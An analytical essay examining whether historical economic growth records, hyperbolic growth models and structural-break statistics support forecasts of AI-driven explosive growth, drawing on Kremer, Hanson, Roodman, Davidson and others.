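Both forecasts would have been accurate enough over the horizons in the AI debate. Growth per person was 0.19 percent a year from 1760 to 1780, about what the earlier record implied. A better test starts in 1830, just before the fastest change. With the next half-century of data added, the same method gives a 90 percent range of −0.5 to 1.0 percent a year for the following 40 years. Growth turned out to be 1.2 percent, about a fifth of a percentage point above the range.

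A well-informed observer would also have considered the Netherlands, the closest precedent. Wrigley points out that 34 percent of the Dutch lived in towns of 5,000 or more by 1700, a larger share than in England a century later. Dutch labour had also moved out of farming early. But the Dutch economy stagnated in the eighteenth century, and the urban share fell to 29.5 percent. Adam Smith saw Britain as following the Dutch path, and a forecaster who agreed had good reason to expect British growth to peter out too.

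### Ratios and differences

The English case shows that a growth trend several times as long as the American one can end, and that a forecast that extends it can be wrong by a factor of five. This is a serious problem for the view that 150 years of steady growth rules out a new regime. It is much weaker evidence for AI-driven growth of 10 or 30 percent a year, because its strength there depends on how large England's change was and how quickly it came.

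Davidson extrapolates to 30 percent growth from the earlier tenfold rise, from 0.3 to 3 percent. Benjamin Jones objected that this ratio depends on which old growth rate one divides by. If growth was once 0.03 percent, it has risen a hundredfold, and if it was zero, the ratio is infinite. The difference between the old and new rates is much more stable, at about 3 percentage points (including population growth), and Jones wrote that history contains nothing like a jump of 30 percentage points.

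The English estimates support this objection. Crafts and Mills estimate that growth in GDP per person was 34 times as fast after 1822 as before 1663, but their interval for the earlier rate includes zero. Measured from the eighteenth-century rate, the increase is about fourfold. Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that productivity growth rose from zero in 1600, which is an infinite proportional increase, and then by a factor of two and a half in 1810. All four increases are between 0.2 and 1 percentage point.

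In reply to Jones, Davidson imagined economists in 1600 debating whether growth could ever reach 3 percent a year. One notes that growth has increased tenfold, from 0.03 to 0.3 percent, and won't rule out another tenfold rise. The other says history supports adding only 0.3 points, and 3 percent would mean doubling the economy in 25 years, which sounds absurd. The first economist would have been right. Davidson also proposed using only old growth rates that lasted for several doublings of output, which stops the ratio of new to old growth from becoming arbitrarily large. Applied to output per person, that rule would exclude the English figure of 0.03 percent, because doubling at that rate takes 2,300 years.

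Davidson's example is a good answer to someone who dismisses 30 percent growth because it sounds crazy, but the first economist would have waited more than three centuries to be proved right. If AI adds 1 to 2 points to the growth of output per person, as the industrial revolution did, growth rises from 2 percent to 3 or 4 percent, a little below Moll and Imas's baseline. If AI multiplies growth by four, it reaches 8 percent. Neither way of extrapolating has much theory behind it, and one past case isn't enough to choose between them, yet that choice accounts for most of the gap between moderate and extreme forecasts.

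Jones also compared 30 percent annual growth with past growth. All the inventions in history have raised American income per person to about 100 times the subsistence level. Growth of 30 percent a year would multiply it by about 700 in the next 25 years.

### How fast growth changed

The analogy between the industrial revolution and an AI-driven growth explosion is weakest on speed. British GDP per person grew about 0.3 percent a year in 1700–1760 and 1.2 percent in 1830–1870. The growth rate rose by 0.9 points over the 120 years between the midpoints of those periods, or less than a tenth of a point per decade. Britain did not sustain growth above 2 percent a year until after the Second World War, when it averaged 2.4 percent from 1950 to 1973. A rise from 2 to 10 percent within ten years would be about a hundred times as fast as the acceleration during the industrial revolution.

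People who expect an AI-driven growth explosion can reasonably argue that AI will spread faster than steam engines did, because people had to build the engines, ship them and learn to run them, while software copies in seconds. They may well be right, but their argument rests on the properties of AI, and the English record provides no further evidence for it.

Countries that industrialised later grew faster. Crafts estimated that continental European countries took about a third as long as Britain to go from an income of $400 per person to $550 (in 1970 dollars). Japan's growth after the Second World War is the most striking case among today's rich countries. Of the 17 rich countries for which Pritchett compiled growth rates, Japan had the lowest income in 1870, at $622 per person.

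| Period | Japan, growth per person | United States, growth per person |
|---|---|---|
| 1870–1960 | 1.9% | 1.7% |
| 1960–1980 | 6.3% | 2.5% |
| 1980–1994 | 2.9% | 1.5% |

Japanese output per person more than tripled in the 20 years after 1960, which shows that growth in a large country can change quickly. Growth was more than 4 percentage points above the long-run average for two decades, far closer to what AI forecasters have in mind than anything in English history.

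Japan did this by adopting methods that already existed. These growth rates imply that its income per person was about 35 percent of the American level in 1960 and 72 percent in 1980, and growth fell by more than half once most of the gap had closed. Every poor country could in principle have borrowed the same methods, but most did not catch up. Pritchett estimated that the income of the richest country rose from about 9 times that of the poorest in 1870 to 45 times in 1990. Treating Japan as a typical result of access to better technology is therefore selective, as is treating the stable growth of the United States as typical.

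I still think the growth miracles are better evidence than the industrial revolution on one narrow question, which is how fast a society can build factories, retrain workers and change what it consumes when the inventions already exist. If AI made inventing quick and cheap, the speed of these changes would become the main limit on growth. Japan grew at over 6 percent for 20 years, and other poor countries have had spells of 10 percent or more, so societies can absorb growth of 6 to 10 percent. No country has sustained anything near 30 percent.

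The comparison could overstate or understate how fast AI could raise growth. Japan could see from American experience which machines worked, while the United States would have to find that out as it went. The United States would also have to scrap more existing equipment, and Jones expects resistance from the owners of that equipment and from workers whose skills lose their value. But AI could supply workers as well as inventions, and no miracle economy could import workers in bulk.

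Davidson argued that AI could bring about a kind of catch-up growth even at the frontier. Average world income is around $10,000 per person, while some people consume more than $1 million a year. Raising everyone to that level would multiply output per person by 100, and doing it in 18 years would take growth of about 30 percent a year, without any new products. AI could close part of the gap by supplying expert medical advice, tutoring or legal work to everyone. But much of what the very rich buy is land in particular places or the full-time attention of other people, which can't be supplied to everyone at once.

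## Models in which growth accelerates without limit

England seems to have switched from one growth regime to another, but the world economy may have followed a single rule for thousands of years, with growth speeding up as the economy got bigger. If so, the industrial revolution continued a long acceleration, and the steady 2 percent growth since 1870 is the exception that needs explaining. Slate Star Codex's *1960* gives a popular version, in which an economist in ancient Egypt could have plotted how long the economy took to double and predicted infinite output around the early twenty-first century.

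### How output can reach infinity at a fixed date

Under exponential growth, the growth rate is the same whatever the size of the economy. Suppose instead that it rises with output y:

growth rate of y = s × y^B

Here s is a constant and B measures how strongly the level of output affects its growth rate. If B is 0, growth is exponential. If B is 1, the growth rate doubles whenever output doubles, and if B is 0.5, it rises by 41 percent.

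The growth rate is (dy/dt)/y, so the equation is the same as dy/dt = s × y^(1+B). Integrating it from a starting level y₀ gives

y^(−B) = y₀^(−B) − sBt

The left side is 1 divided by y^B. It falls in a straight line over time, and when it reaches zero, output is infinite. Setting it to zero gives the date:

t* = y₀^(−B) / (sB) = 1 / (B × g₀)

where g₀ is the growth rate at the start. An economy growing at 3 percent with B = 1 therefore has 33 years left, and one with B = 0.5 has 67. Any B above zero leads to infinity eventually.

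If B = 1, an economy that starts at size 1 and initially grows at 0.1 percent a year has size 1,000/(1,000 − t) in year t. Its size reaches infinity after 1,000 years.

| Year | Size | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.1% |
| 500 | 2 | 0.2% |
| 750 | 4 | 0.4% |
| 875 | 8 | 0.8% |
| 969 | 32 | 3.2% |
| 990 | 100 | 10% |
| 999 | 1,000 | 100% |

Each doubling of output takes half as long as the one before. People living in the first 500 years would hardly notice growth. A historian writing in year 970 would probably describe a long stagnation and a sudden takeoff, even though growth followed the same rule throughout.

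### More people, more ideas

*Population Growth and Technological Change* (Kremer, 1993) gives an economic reason for growth to be faster when the population is larger. An idea costs the same to invent however many people use it, so if everyone has the same chance of inventing something, a population twice as large improves technology twice as fast. Kremer also assumed, following Thomas Malthus, that for most of history people had more surviving children whenever income rose, until income per person fell back to its old level. Under that assumption, better technology increased the population but did not make people permanently richer.

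Output is A × p^α, where A is technology, p is population and α is below 1 because land is fixed. Income per person is therefore A × p^(α−1). If income per person always returns to the same level, a 1 percent rise in A raises population by 1/(1 − α) percent, which is 3 percent when α is two-thirds. Technology's growth rate is proportional to p, so population's growth rate is too, which gives the hyperbolic equation with B = 1.

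Kremer tested this on estimates of world population from one million BC to 1990. Across 37 intervals, annual population growth in percent was about 0.52 times the population in billions, and this rule accounted for 92 percent of the variation. For 1900, when the population was 1.6 billion, it gives 0.85 percent, compared with an actual figure of 0.83. When Kremer estimated the exponent from the data, the result was 1.03 with a standard error of 0.08, although a fairly wide range of values fitted almost as well.

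Another of Kremer's tests relies much less on ancient population counts. Around 10,000 BC, rising seas flooded the land bridges and cut off the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island from one another. If more people produce more ideas, the larger regions should have advanced faster. By 1500 the ranking by technology matched the ranking by land area. The Old World had about 4.9 people per square kilometre, the Americas 0.4 and Australia 0.03, and the last inhabitants of Flinders Island had died out thousands of years earlier. Chance would produce that order once in 120 times. This is decent evidence that population size matters, but the regions also differed in climate and in the plants and animals people could domesticate, and five cases are too few to separate these causes.

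### Separate modes or one noisy curve

*Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 1998) divides the same history into periods of steady growth. It uses 54 estimates of world output over two million years, mostly from the economist Brad De Long. Hanson's preferred model combines three exponential curves, and growth speeds up as each new curve overtakes the last. Output doubled about every 224,000 years under hunting and every 909 years under farming. Under industry, the doubling time falls towards 6.3 years. The model's average error was 1.7 percent, compared with 10 percent for the best hyperbola.

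Hanson then assumed that the next mode would be faster than industry by about the same factor as earlier modes had been faster than their predecessors. The world economy would then double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. The calculation uses only three past ratios, one of which compares growth among early humans with the growth of animal brains. The date of the change is even less certain. Depending on which earlier mode Hanson used as a guide, and on how he measured its length, it was due in 1976, 1996, 2067, 2072, 2075 or 2120.

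To test the models, Hanson refitted them to data ending in 1900. A version with four exponentials predicted that output would grow 35-fold by 2000, close to the actual 37-fold. The preferred version predicted only 22-fold growth. It also seems to overstate growth since 2000. Its parameters imply world growth of about 5 percent a year in 2000, rising to 5.5 percent by 2020, but world output doubled between 2000 and 2019, which is 3.7 percent a year, or about 4.4 percent with the allowance for better products that De Long built into the series.

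Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, kept the single hyperbolic equation but added random shocks that continually push output up or down. Because growth depends on output, each shock also changes later growth, so a plague or a lucky invention can shift the future path by centuries. Earlier studies fitted a smooth curve and treated deviations from it as separate errors, which ignores this compounding. Roodman's method gives a probability distribution of possible outputs for each date, given the previous observation.

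The main series has 36 estimates of world output from 10,000 BC to 2019, and the oldest count a third as much as the newest. The estimate of B is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. Actual output mostly lies between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the histories that the fitted model generates. In the fitted model, starting from output in 2019, the median year in which output becomes infinite is 2047, with a standard error of 8 years, and the probability that output never explodes is about 1 in 10^69.

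That last figure assumes that the equation is right, and Roodman did not believe that output would become infinite. The median date also assumes faster growth than the world had. By the formula above, ignoring the shocks, reaching infinity 28 years after 2019 with B = 0.55 requires growth of about 6.5 percent in 2019, but actual growth was 3.7 percent. Starting from the actual rate would move the date to about 2069. In the model, growth depends only on the current size of the economy, so several decades of slower growth affect the forecast only by shifting the estimates of s and B, and the simulated economy returns immediately to the faster growth path.

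The model also fails on output per person, the quantity that sceptics care about. When Roodman fitted it to French data, as a stand-in for the technological frontier, the typical simulated history exploded by 6600 BC.

### How much of the early data is guesswork

Most of these curves use population figures from the *Atlas of World Population History* by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones (1978). Guinnane argues in *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World* that their figures for years before 1500 are little more than guesses for most countries. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel (2020) traced Kremer's numbers for 10,000 to 400 BC back to a single speculative paragraph in an older book. Other population histories give similar totals, but mainly because their compilers copied and adjusted one another's figures.

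Researchers rely on output figures from the economic historian Angus Maddison, whose series goes back to the year 1. Many of the entries before 1820 are assumptions. For Austria, Denmark, Finland and Sweden, Maddison assumed that output per person grew 0.17 percent a year from 1500 to 1820, according to EH.net's review of *The World Economy*. For Canada, Australia and New Zealand, he entered $400 per person in 1500, 1600 and 1700. A curve fitted to such numbers will naturally show growth accelerating. Gregory Clark called the numbers before 1820 "fictions" in *A. Maddison*, his review of a later Maddison book for Connections. In an appendix to the OECD's *The World Economy*, Maddison described an earlier set of these figures as a rough estimate, made mainly "to emphasise the dramatic acceleration of growth" that came afterwards.

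Roodman also assumed that income per person was $400 in 10,000 BC and that, between Maddison's dates before 1500, it rose and fell with population. As a result, income per person in the series drops from $551 to $541 between 1300 and 1400, although the Black Death made the survivors richer in England and probably in much of Europe.

Kremer's defence was that random errors would hide the relationship between population and growth instead of creating it. If a population figure is too low, growth over the next interval looks too fast, so small populations seem to grow quickly. Kremer also argued that McEvedy and Jones pictured populations jumping after a major invention and then levelling off, which would bias their guesses against a smooth acceleration.

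Even very large errors in the data would also not change the conclusion that ancient growth was slow. On Kremer's figures, population rose from 4 million in 10,000 BC to 170 million in the year 1, or 0.037 percent a year. If the starting figure were ten times too high or too low, the rate would still be between about 0.01 and 0.06 percent.

The shape of the curve is much less certain. Estimated population growth from the year 1 to 1500 was 0.061 percent a year, well above the earlier rate, and this is one of the few signs of acceleration before modern times. A commenter in the online discussion of Garfinkel's essay pointed out that the acceleration could disappear if the estimate of the year 1 population is too low by a factor of 1.5. If 255 million people were alive then instead of 170 million, growth would have slowed slightly, from 0.042 percent a year before that date to 0.034 percent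 after it.

Roodman also tested for large errors by scaling the ancient output figures up or down by as much as a factor of 2.7. B stayed between 0.49 and 0.62, and the median explosion date stayed between 2043 and 2050. But this test shifts all the old figures in the same direction, so it does not cover the case in which the figure for one date is too high and the next too low. Errors of that kind matter most for telling a smooth curve from a series of steps.

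### Smooth acceleration or a few jumps

Garfinkel concluded that growth certainly rose in the centuries around the industrial revolution, but that almost nothing suggests this continued an older hyperbolic trend. A one-off transition fits at least as well. The best-founded estimates for earlier periods, including recent archaeological ones, conflicted weakly with a steady acceleration. Among the alternatives to a hyperbola, Garfinkel guessed that growth followed an untidy pattern, with a rough ceiling in each era and no clean exponentials underlying the noisy data.

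The commenter replied that a model with three exponentials has about twice as many parameters as a hyperbola and should therefore fit much better even if it is wrong. This weakens Hanson's comparison of errors, since his preferred model has eight parameters and a hyperbola has at most three. An average error of 1.7 percent also means little when a population figure may be wrong by half. Growth since 1500, where the data are best, rose over several centuries rather than in a single jump, so it fits a smooth acceleration better than three exponentials. That seems right for the world as a whole, although a new growth regime that starts in one country and spreads slowly would also look like a smooth acceleration in world totals.

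In the same discussion under *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Roodman objected that Garfinkel had mostly tested whether B equals 1, although an explosion requires only that B be above zero. Roodman added that nobody can say how badly a curve fits without an explicit model of the errors, because any curve fits if the errors can take any form.

But Roodman accepted that growth may well have accelerated in episodes. When he fitted his own model to data ending in 1700, the probability of output as high as that observed in 1820 was only about 1 in 10. The observations for 1820, 1870 and 1913 then climb steadily through the predicted range, which independent shocks should not produce. He doubted that episodic acceleration helps sceptics much. If Hanson's growth modes kept replacing one another, each far faster than the last, they too would lead to a singularity, meaning infinite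 output at a finite date.

Even on the episodic view, growth has jumped before and could jump again, but the curve can't be used to predict when. This is a much weaker claim than a forecast with a median explosion date of 2047, and it is about as much as the evidence from before 1500 can support.

### Did the industrial revolution leave a mark?

Nielsen (2016), in *Mathematical Analysis of the Historical Economic Growth*, went further than any of these writers and argued that the industrial revolution did not change the path of world output at all. If B is 1, output divided into 1 falls in a straight line, as the derivation above showed. Nielsen plotted 1 divided by Maddison's world GDP and found a line from the year 1000 to 1955:

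1/GDP = 0.01684 − 0.000008539 × year

GDP is in billions of 1990 dollars adjusted for price differences between countries. The line reaches zero in 1972. Nielsen saw no sign of a takeoff in the line and concluded that stagnation and takeoff are illusions that hyperbolic curves create.

Anyone can test this by turning the line back into output and comparing it with Maddison's figures.

| Year | Nielsen's curve ($ billion) | Maddison's estimate ($ billion) | Gap |
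|---|---|---|---|
| 1500 | 250 | 250 | 0% |
| 1700 | 430 | 370 | −14% |
| 1820 | 770 | 690 | −10% |
| 1870 | 1,150 | 1,110 | −3% |
| 1913 | 1,980 | 2,730 | +38% |
| 1950 | 5,290 | 5,340 | +1% |

Output went from 14 percent below the curve in 1700 to 38 percent above it in 1913, and two world wars and a depression then brought it back to the curve. Between 1870 and 1913 output grew by 2.1 percent a year, compared with 1.3 percent on the curve. Industrialisation did affect growth, but Nielsen's graph hides this because it plots 1 divided by output, which compresses all the large modern values into a thin strip near zero. The 38 percent gap in 1913 takes up less than 2 percent of the graph's height.

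Nielsen's regional results are also evidence against a single law. The fitted curves reach infinity in 1897 for the former Soviet Union, 1929 for Western Europe and 2040 for Asia. Hyperbolas with different end dates do not add up to a hyperbola, so the straight line for the world must be partly a coincidence. In Africa, Nielsen did find a change around 1820, when the key parameter rose more than fourfold. The data point for the year 1 is 77 percent off the world curve.

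The claim is partly true. Britain produced only about a twentieth of world output in 1820, so even a sharp change there would barely show in the world total. In Kremer's results for population, a test on the whole sample finds no break in 1800, but a test on data ending in 1960 can find one. The slowdown after 1960 adds so much noise to the full sample that it hides the earlier acceleration.

### The curves failed after about 1960

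In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a hyperbola to 2,000 years of world population estimates and predicted, partly in jest, that the population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. That day has passed, and the population is a little over 8 billion and growing by less than 1 percent a year.

| Fit | Data | Date of infinity |
|---|---|---|
| Nielsen | World output, 1000–1955 | 1972 |
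| Hanson's hyperbola | World output, two million BC to 2000 | 2004 |
| Roodman, De Long's figures | World output, 10,000 BC to 2000 | 2022 |
| Von Foerster and colleagues | World population, about 2,000 years | 2026 |
| Roodman, own figures | World output, 10,000 BC to 2000 | 2031 |
| Roodman, own figures | World output, 10,000 BC to 2019 | 2047 |

Four of the six dates have passed. Roodman's two fits to his own figures show the problem best, because they use the same method and nearly the same data. Adding 19 years of observations made the date 16 years later. Since 1960, each new observation of world output has fallen lower in the range that Roodman's model predicts.

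Kremer's rule for population broke down in the same way. For 2020, when the world had nearly 8 billion people, it gives growth of about 4 percent a year, four times the actual rate. World population growth peaked at about 2 percent a year in the 1960s and has fallen since.

Kremer rejected the comparison that a defender of the hyperbola might draw between the recent slowdown in population growth and earlier temporary drops below the curve. The earlier drops came from disasters, including the Black Death and, in the seventeenth century, the Thirty Years' War in central Europe and the fall of the Ming dynasty in China, whereas the recent slowdown came with rising incomes.

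### The demographic transition

Kremer's loop depends on people having more children as their incomes rise. In rich countries this pattern ended in the late nineteenth century, which Davidson dates to about 1880, and families had fewer children as incomes rose further. This was part of the demographic transition, the shift from high birth and death rates to low ones. Economists explain the fall in births partly by the cost of parents' time, which rises with wages, and partly by the growing value of schooling, which led parents to have fewer children and spend more on each. The rest of the world followed later, and the average number of children per woman worldwide fell from 5.0 in 1950–55 to 2.5 in 2015–20.

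Davidson uses this break to explain both conflicting trends in the growth record. Before 1880, growth in output increased technology, capital and labour. Doubling all three more than doubled output, so each round of the loop was proportionally larger than the last. After that, only technology and capital still responded to output, and Davidson argues that these two together do not have increasing returns. Growth then settled at a pace set by the rising number of researchers and the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas.

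A calculation in Kremer's paper shows how one equation can produce both patterns. Suppose that technology improves each year by

dA/dt = c × p^1.2 × A^0.4

Dividing by A gives a growth rate of c × p^1.2 / A^0.6. A larger population raises this rate, and more advanced technology lowers it because new ideas get harder to find.

- With the Malthusian loop in place and α = 2/3, population is proportional to A³, so A^0.6 is proportional to p^0.2. The growth rate is then proportional to p^1.2 / p^0.2 = p. Growth rises with population and the curve is hyperbolic.
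- Without the loop, suppose that population grows by 1 percent a year whatever happens to income. The growth rate of technology is constant only if p^1.2 and A^0.6 grow equally fast, which requires 1.2 × 1 = 0.6 × g, or g = 2 percent a year.

Kremer chose the exponents 1.2 and 0.4 to make the equation match both facts, so the match is not independent evidence for the equation. But it does show that the same process could have produced both the long acceleration and steady American growth, depending on whether higher output increases the number of people looking for ideas.

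The extrapolated hyperbola is therefore the wrong forecast for an economy without the loop. Steady growth of 2 percent is not a safe forecast either. If population stops growing, the equation gives growth that declines towards zero, so Davidson considers stagnation highly plausible this century unless AI changes the outlook.

Roodman points out a weakness in this explanation. American population growth fell from 2.9 percent a year in the 1820s to 0.7 percent in the 2010s, but growth in output per person did not fall with it. A rising share of people working in research may have offset the decline for a time. Still, if population growth sets the pace, we should expect American growth in output per person to have been less steady than it was.

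The standard models that economists use to project output to 2100 avoid unlimited acceleration only by assuming that technology grows at a constant rate. Roodman showed that if every input depends on output, growth is steady only when the parameters take exactly the right values. Otherwise, inputs dwindle or explode. On this view, believers in a growth explosion can easily explain acceleration with their models, while sceptics have to explain why growth has been so constant. This is a fair theoretical point, but it isn't evidence that growth will stop being constant soon.

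### What the choice of sample decides

Extrapolating the American record since 1870 gives 2 percent growth a year, while extrapolating the world's record since 10,000 BC gives an explosion around the middle of this century. Roodman also tried starting at one million BC, and a simulated history beginning then had a 98 percent chance of never taking off. The data don't determine which starting date to use. People choose one because they believe the same process has operated ever since, and the forecast depends mostly on that belief.

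Roodman defends the long view as an outside view, meaning a forecast from the general record that sets aside the details of the present case. But such a forecast should not ignore the demographic transition, because that transition removed the mechanism that made the curve accelerate. Roodman's own conclusion is also more modest than the date of 2047 suggests. He takes the infinities as a sign that the world economy is less stable than standard growth theory implies, and this instability could lead to explosive growth or to collapse. When he added a natural resource that production uses up, the simulated economy grew rapidly towards infinity and then collapsed to zero.

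Extending the ancient curve is therefore not enough to justify predicting an AI-driven growth explosion. Davidson argues that AI could take the role people once had in the loop, so that more output pays for more AI systems, which produce more ideas and more output. Erdil and Besiroglu, who rely on a similar mechanism, put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even. If AI does take over that role, the long record is a reason to expect accelerating growth. But if AI systems remain dependent on a slowly growing number of human researchers, the record gives no reason to expect growth to accelerate again.

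## Turning a stable record into a probability of a break

Extrapolating a curve requires a belief about what drives growth. A forecaster without one can instead estimate how often growth regimes end and convert that frequency into a probability of a break in the coming decades. The simplest version assumes a constant hazard rate, which is the probability of a break in a given year if none has happened yet.

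### No break in 150 years

If the chance of a break in any given year is h, the chance of going 150 years without one is (1 − h)^150. That is 47 percent if h is 0.5 percent, 22 percent if h is 1 percent and 5 percent if h is 2 percent. Rates much above 2 percent are therefore hard to reconcile with the American record, which gives a 95 percent upper bound of 2 percent and a lower bound of zero.

A single best estimate needs a starting assumption. Laplace's rule of succession, named after the French mathematician, treats every hazard rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely before any data arrive and then applies Bayes' rule. After n years without a break, the probability of at least one break in the next m years is

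m / (n + m + 1)

With n = 150, Laplace's rule gives a 10/161, or about 6 percent, chance of a break in the next ten years and a 74/225, or 33 percent, chance by 2100. Sceptics may find these numbers surprisingly high, since the normal curve fitted to the growth survey put the odds of 10 percent growth at 1 in 3 trillion. For Laplace's rule to give 0.1 percent for the next decade, the stable record would have to be about 10,000 years long.

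Some of the 6 percent comes from the starting assumption, which implies that someone in 1870 should have put the probability of a break the next year at 50 percent. If that person had started at 1 percent, the same 150 years would leave a probability of 4 percent for the next ten years and 23 percent by 2100. The calculation also assumes that no break occurred. Charles Jones's test would have detected a lasting rise of 3 percentage points nine times in ten, but would have missed a 1-point rise four times in five. The count is therefore reliable only for large breaks, though those are the kind in dispute.

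### Years, doublings or technologies

The American record contains no breaks because it starts after the last one. World output gives a longer record. By Davidson's dates, world growth rose tenfold between 5000 BCE and 1400, and tenfold again between 1400 and the early twentieth century. If a forecaster has seen k breaks in a record of length T, and starts with every rate equally likely, the probability of at least one more over a further length m is

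1 − (T / (T + m))^(k+1)

The length can be measured in years or in doublings of output. Doublings may better reflect the opportunity for a break, because the economy changed more between 1900 and 2000 than in any thousand years of early farming. World output was perhaps $1.6 billion in 10,000 BCE (4 million people at $400 each) and is now roughly $70 trillion in the same dollars, which makes about 15 doublings. At 3 percent growth, it will go through 0.4 of a doubling in the next ten years and about three by 2100.

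| Record | Breaks | Next ten years | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States since 1870, 150 years | 0 | 6% | 33% |
| World since 1400, about 625 years | 1 | 3% | 20% |
| World since 10,000 BCE, 12,000 years | 2 | 0.2% | 2% |
| World since 10,000 BCE, 15 doublings | 2 | 8% | 44% |

The last two rows use the same history and the same two breaks, but their ten-year estimates differ by a factor of about 30. For the American record, it makes no difference whether we count in years or doublings, because at steady growth the two accumulate in proportion.

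A forecaster can also count technologies. Electricity, the car, the computer and the internet all failed to move American growth for long, so Laplace's rule gives the next such technology a 1/(4 + 2), or 17 percent, chance of doing so. A list of 20 such technologies would give under 5 percent. A forecaster who thinks growth regimes get shorter each time, as Hanson's growth modes did, would reject all of these constant rates.

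None of these counts is wrong, but they differ in what they treat as a fair comparison for the present, and the growth data don't settle that. Still, it is hard to find a reasonable way of counting that makes the probability of a break by 2100 negligible. Getting a very low number requires counting in years over the whole farming era, when the economy barely changed from one century to the next.

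### How large a break would be

A hazard rate gives the chance of a break but not its size. Pesaran, Pettenuzzo and Timmermann (2004), in *Forecasting Time Series Subject to Multiple Structural Breaks*, proposed a way to learn about both from past breaks.

1. Divide the series into regimes. Within each one, the data follow the same kind of equation, with their own average, persistence and volatility.
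2. Assume that nature draws each regime's parameters from one common distribution, and estimate its centre and spread from the regimes so far. If past regimes resemble one another, the next one will probably resemble them too. If they differ widely, a break could lead almost anywhere.
3. Estimate p, the chance of staying in the current regime for one more period, from how long it has lasted. Before the data, p follows a Beta(a, b) distribution, a standard curve for an unknown probability. After n periods it follows Beta(a + n, b + 1), with an average of (a + n) / (a + b + n + 1).
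4. Forecast with a weighted average of the possible futures. If no break comes, the current parameters continue. If one does, the method draws new parameters from the common distribution. The weight on a break rises with the forecast horizon.

With the neutral setting a = b = 0.5 and 150 years of steady growth, the average p is 150.5/152, which implies a 1 percent chance of a break each year and about 9 percent over ten years. The ten-year figure is higher than Laplace's 6 percent because the formula counts a break at the end of the current regime, which hasn't happened in the American case.

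Pesaran and colleagues tried the method on the interest rate of three-month US Treasury bills. They found six breaks between 1947 and 1997 and then forecast the next five years. The typical error was 1.36 percentage points, compared with 2.00 to 2.06 for three standard methods. Rates fell sharply after 2000, and in 2001 and 2002 the actual rate was in the outer tenth of the predicted range two-thirds of the time for a version that ruled out new breaks, but never for the version that allowed them. This is encouraging, but every forecast started from December 1997, so the results test the method around only one break.

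Pesaran and colleagues think the method worked because they could estimate the common distribution fairly precisely. The interest-rate data contained seven regimes, and the break after 2000 resembled earlier ones. There is much less evidence about breaks in growth at the technological frontier. Even a generous list has only four: three changes that Crafts and Mills estimated in the English growth rate (from 0.03 to 0.84 percent, then to 0.27, then to 1.03), and the rise in the leading economy's growth from about 1.1 percent before the First World War to 1.9 percent after 1940. Suppose a forecaster knows only these four changes and that a fifth is about to happen. How likely is it to be as large as a jump from 2 to 10 percent?

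| Treatment of the four past changes | Average past change | Chance that the next is as large as 2 to 10 percent |
|---|---|---|
| In percentage points, average and spread known exactly | +0.45 points | 1 in 10^28 |
| In percentage points, average and spread estimated from four cases | +0.45 points | 1 in 900 |
| As ratios, average and spread estimated from four cases | 2.8-fold | 40% |

The first row uses a normal curve and the other two use Student's t-distribution, which has fatter tails because four cases give only a rough estimate of the spread. Neither the 40 percent nor the 1 in 10^28 should be taken seriously as a forecast. The 40 percent depends heavily on the 28-fold rise from 0.03 to 0.84 percent, and the estimate of 0.03 could easily have been zero. A few small breaks show that small breaks happen, but the probability they imply for an enormous one depends almost entirely on the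 curve and units the forecaster picks.

Pesaran and colleagues suggest letting the chance of a break depend on outside conditions, such as the likelihood of an oil shock. That is closer to how people think about AI. Those who expect a growth explosion expect it because of what machines may soon be able to do, not because a regime has lasted 150 years and is due to end.

### A model the record cannot rule out

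In a permanent model of American growth, growth averages 2 percent forever. In a switch model, growth averages 2 percent until AI has automated most work, and then becomes much faster. AI had not automated most work by 2020, so both models assign the same probability to each year's growth from 1870 to 2020.

Bayes' rule multiplies the odds between two models by the ratio of the probabilities they assign to the data. Here that ratio equals 1, so the odds don't change, and they wouldn't change even if the record were 1,500 years long.

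Under a constant hazard rate, 150 years of stable growth are evidence against a future break, because a break could have happened in any year and each year without one lowers the estimated probability a little. The switch model did not allow a break in 1900 or 1960, so the lack of one in those years is not evidence against a later break.

The record does count against some models similar to the switch model. If growth rose in proportion to automation, it should have climbed as machines replaced dockworkers, assembly workers and the people who once did calculations by hand. Anyone who accepts the switch model has to claim that automating nearly everything affects growth differently from automating a lot, and the evidence for that claim has to come from outside the growth data.

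Let g be average growth over some future period. The forecast that combines both models is a mixture:

f(g) = (1 − q) × f_2%(g) + q × f_AI(g), with q = w × a

Here f_2% is the distribution of growth if the old regime continues, and f_AI is the distribution if the switch happens. The weight w is the probability that the switch model is right, and a is the probability that AI automates most work early enough to matter.

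For the next 25 years, let f_2% be a normal distribution with a mean of 1.9 percent and a standard deviation of 0.7 percentage points, which is close to the post-war forecast intervals. Let f_AI be a normal distribution with a mean of 8 percent and a standard deviation of 3 points. A sceptic might choose w = 0.1 and a = 0.2, which makes q 2 percent, while a believer might choose w = 0.6 and a = 0.5, which makes q 30 percent.

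| | Old regime only | Sceptic, q = 2% | Believer, q = 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median growth | 1.9% | 1.9% | 2.3% |
| Average growth | 1.9% | 2.0% | 3.7% |
| 95th percentile | 3.1% | 3.2% | 10.9% |
| Chance of growth above 5% | almost 0 | 1.7% | 25% |

The believer thinks a transformation of the economy is 15 times as likely as the sceptic does, yet their medians are less than half a point apart. Central forecasts like those in the growth survey are therefore a poor guide to how likely people think an explosion is. The believer and the sceptic can both learn a good deal about f_2% from the record since 1870, but nothing about w.

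### The case for a low weight

The sceptic's best reply is that a perfect fit is easy to achieve. A model could also have growth stay at 2 percent until 2040, until world population peaks, or until the next pandemic, and then jump. Each of these models fits the data exactly as well as one with permanent 2 percent growth, and we could list endlessly many more, so they can't all deserve much weight.

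Bayesian statistics usually penalises complicated models automatically, because they spread their probability over many outcomes that then fail to happen. The switch model avoids this penalty because its extra assumptions concern only the future. Anyone who prefers simpler models therefore has to include the penalty in w. Suppose every extra assumption halves a model's weight. The switch model assumes that a switch exists, that automation triggers it and that the new growth rate is far higher. These three assumptions give it starting odds of 1 to 8, or w = 11 percent. Someone else could reasonably choose a smaller penalty or a much larger one.

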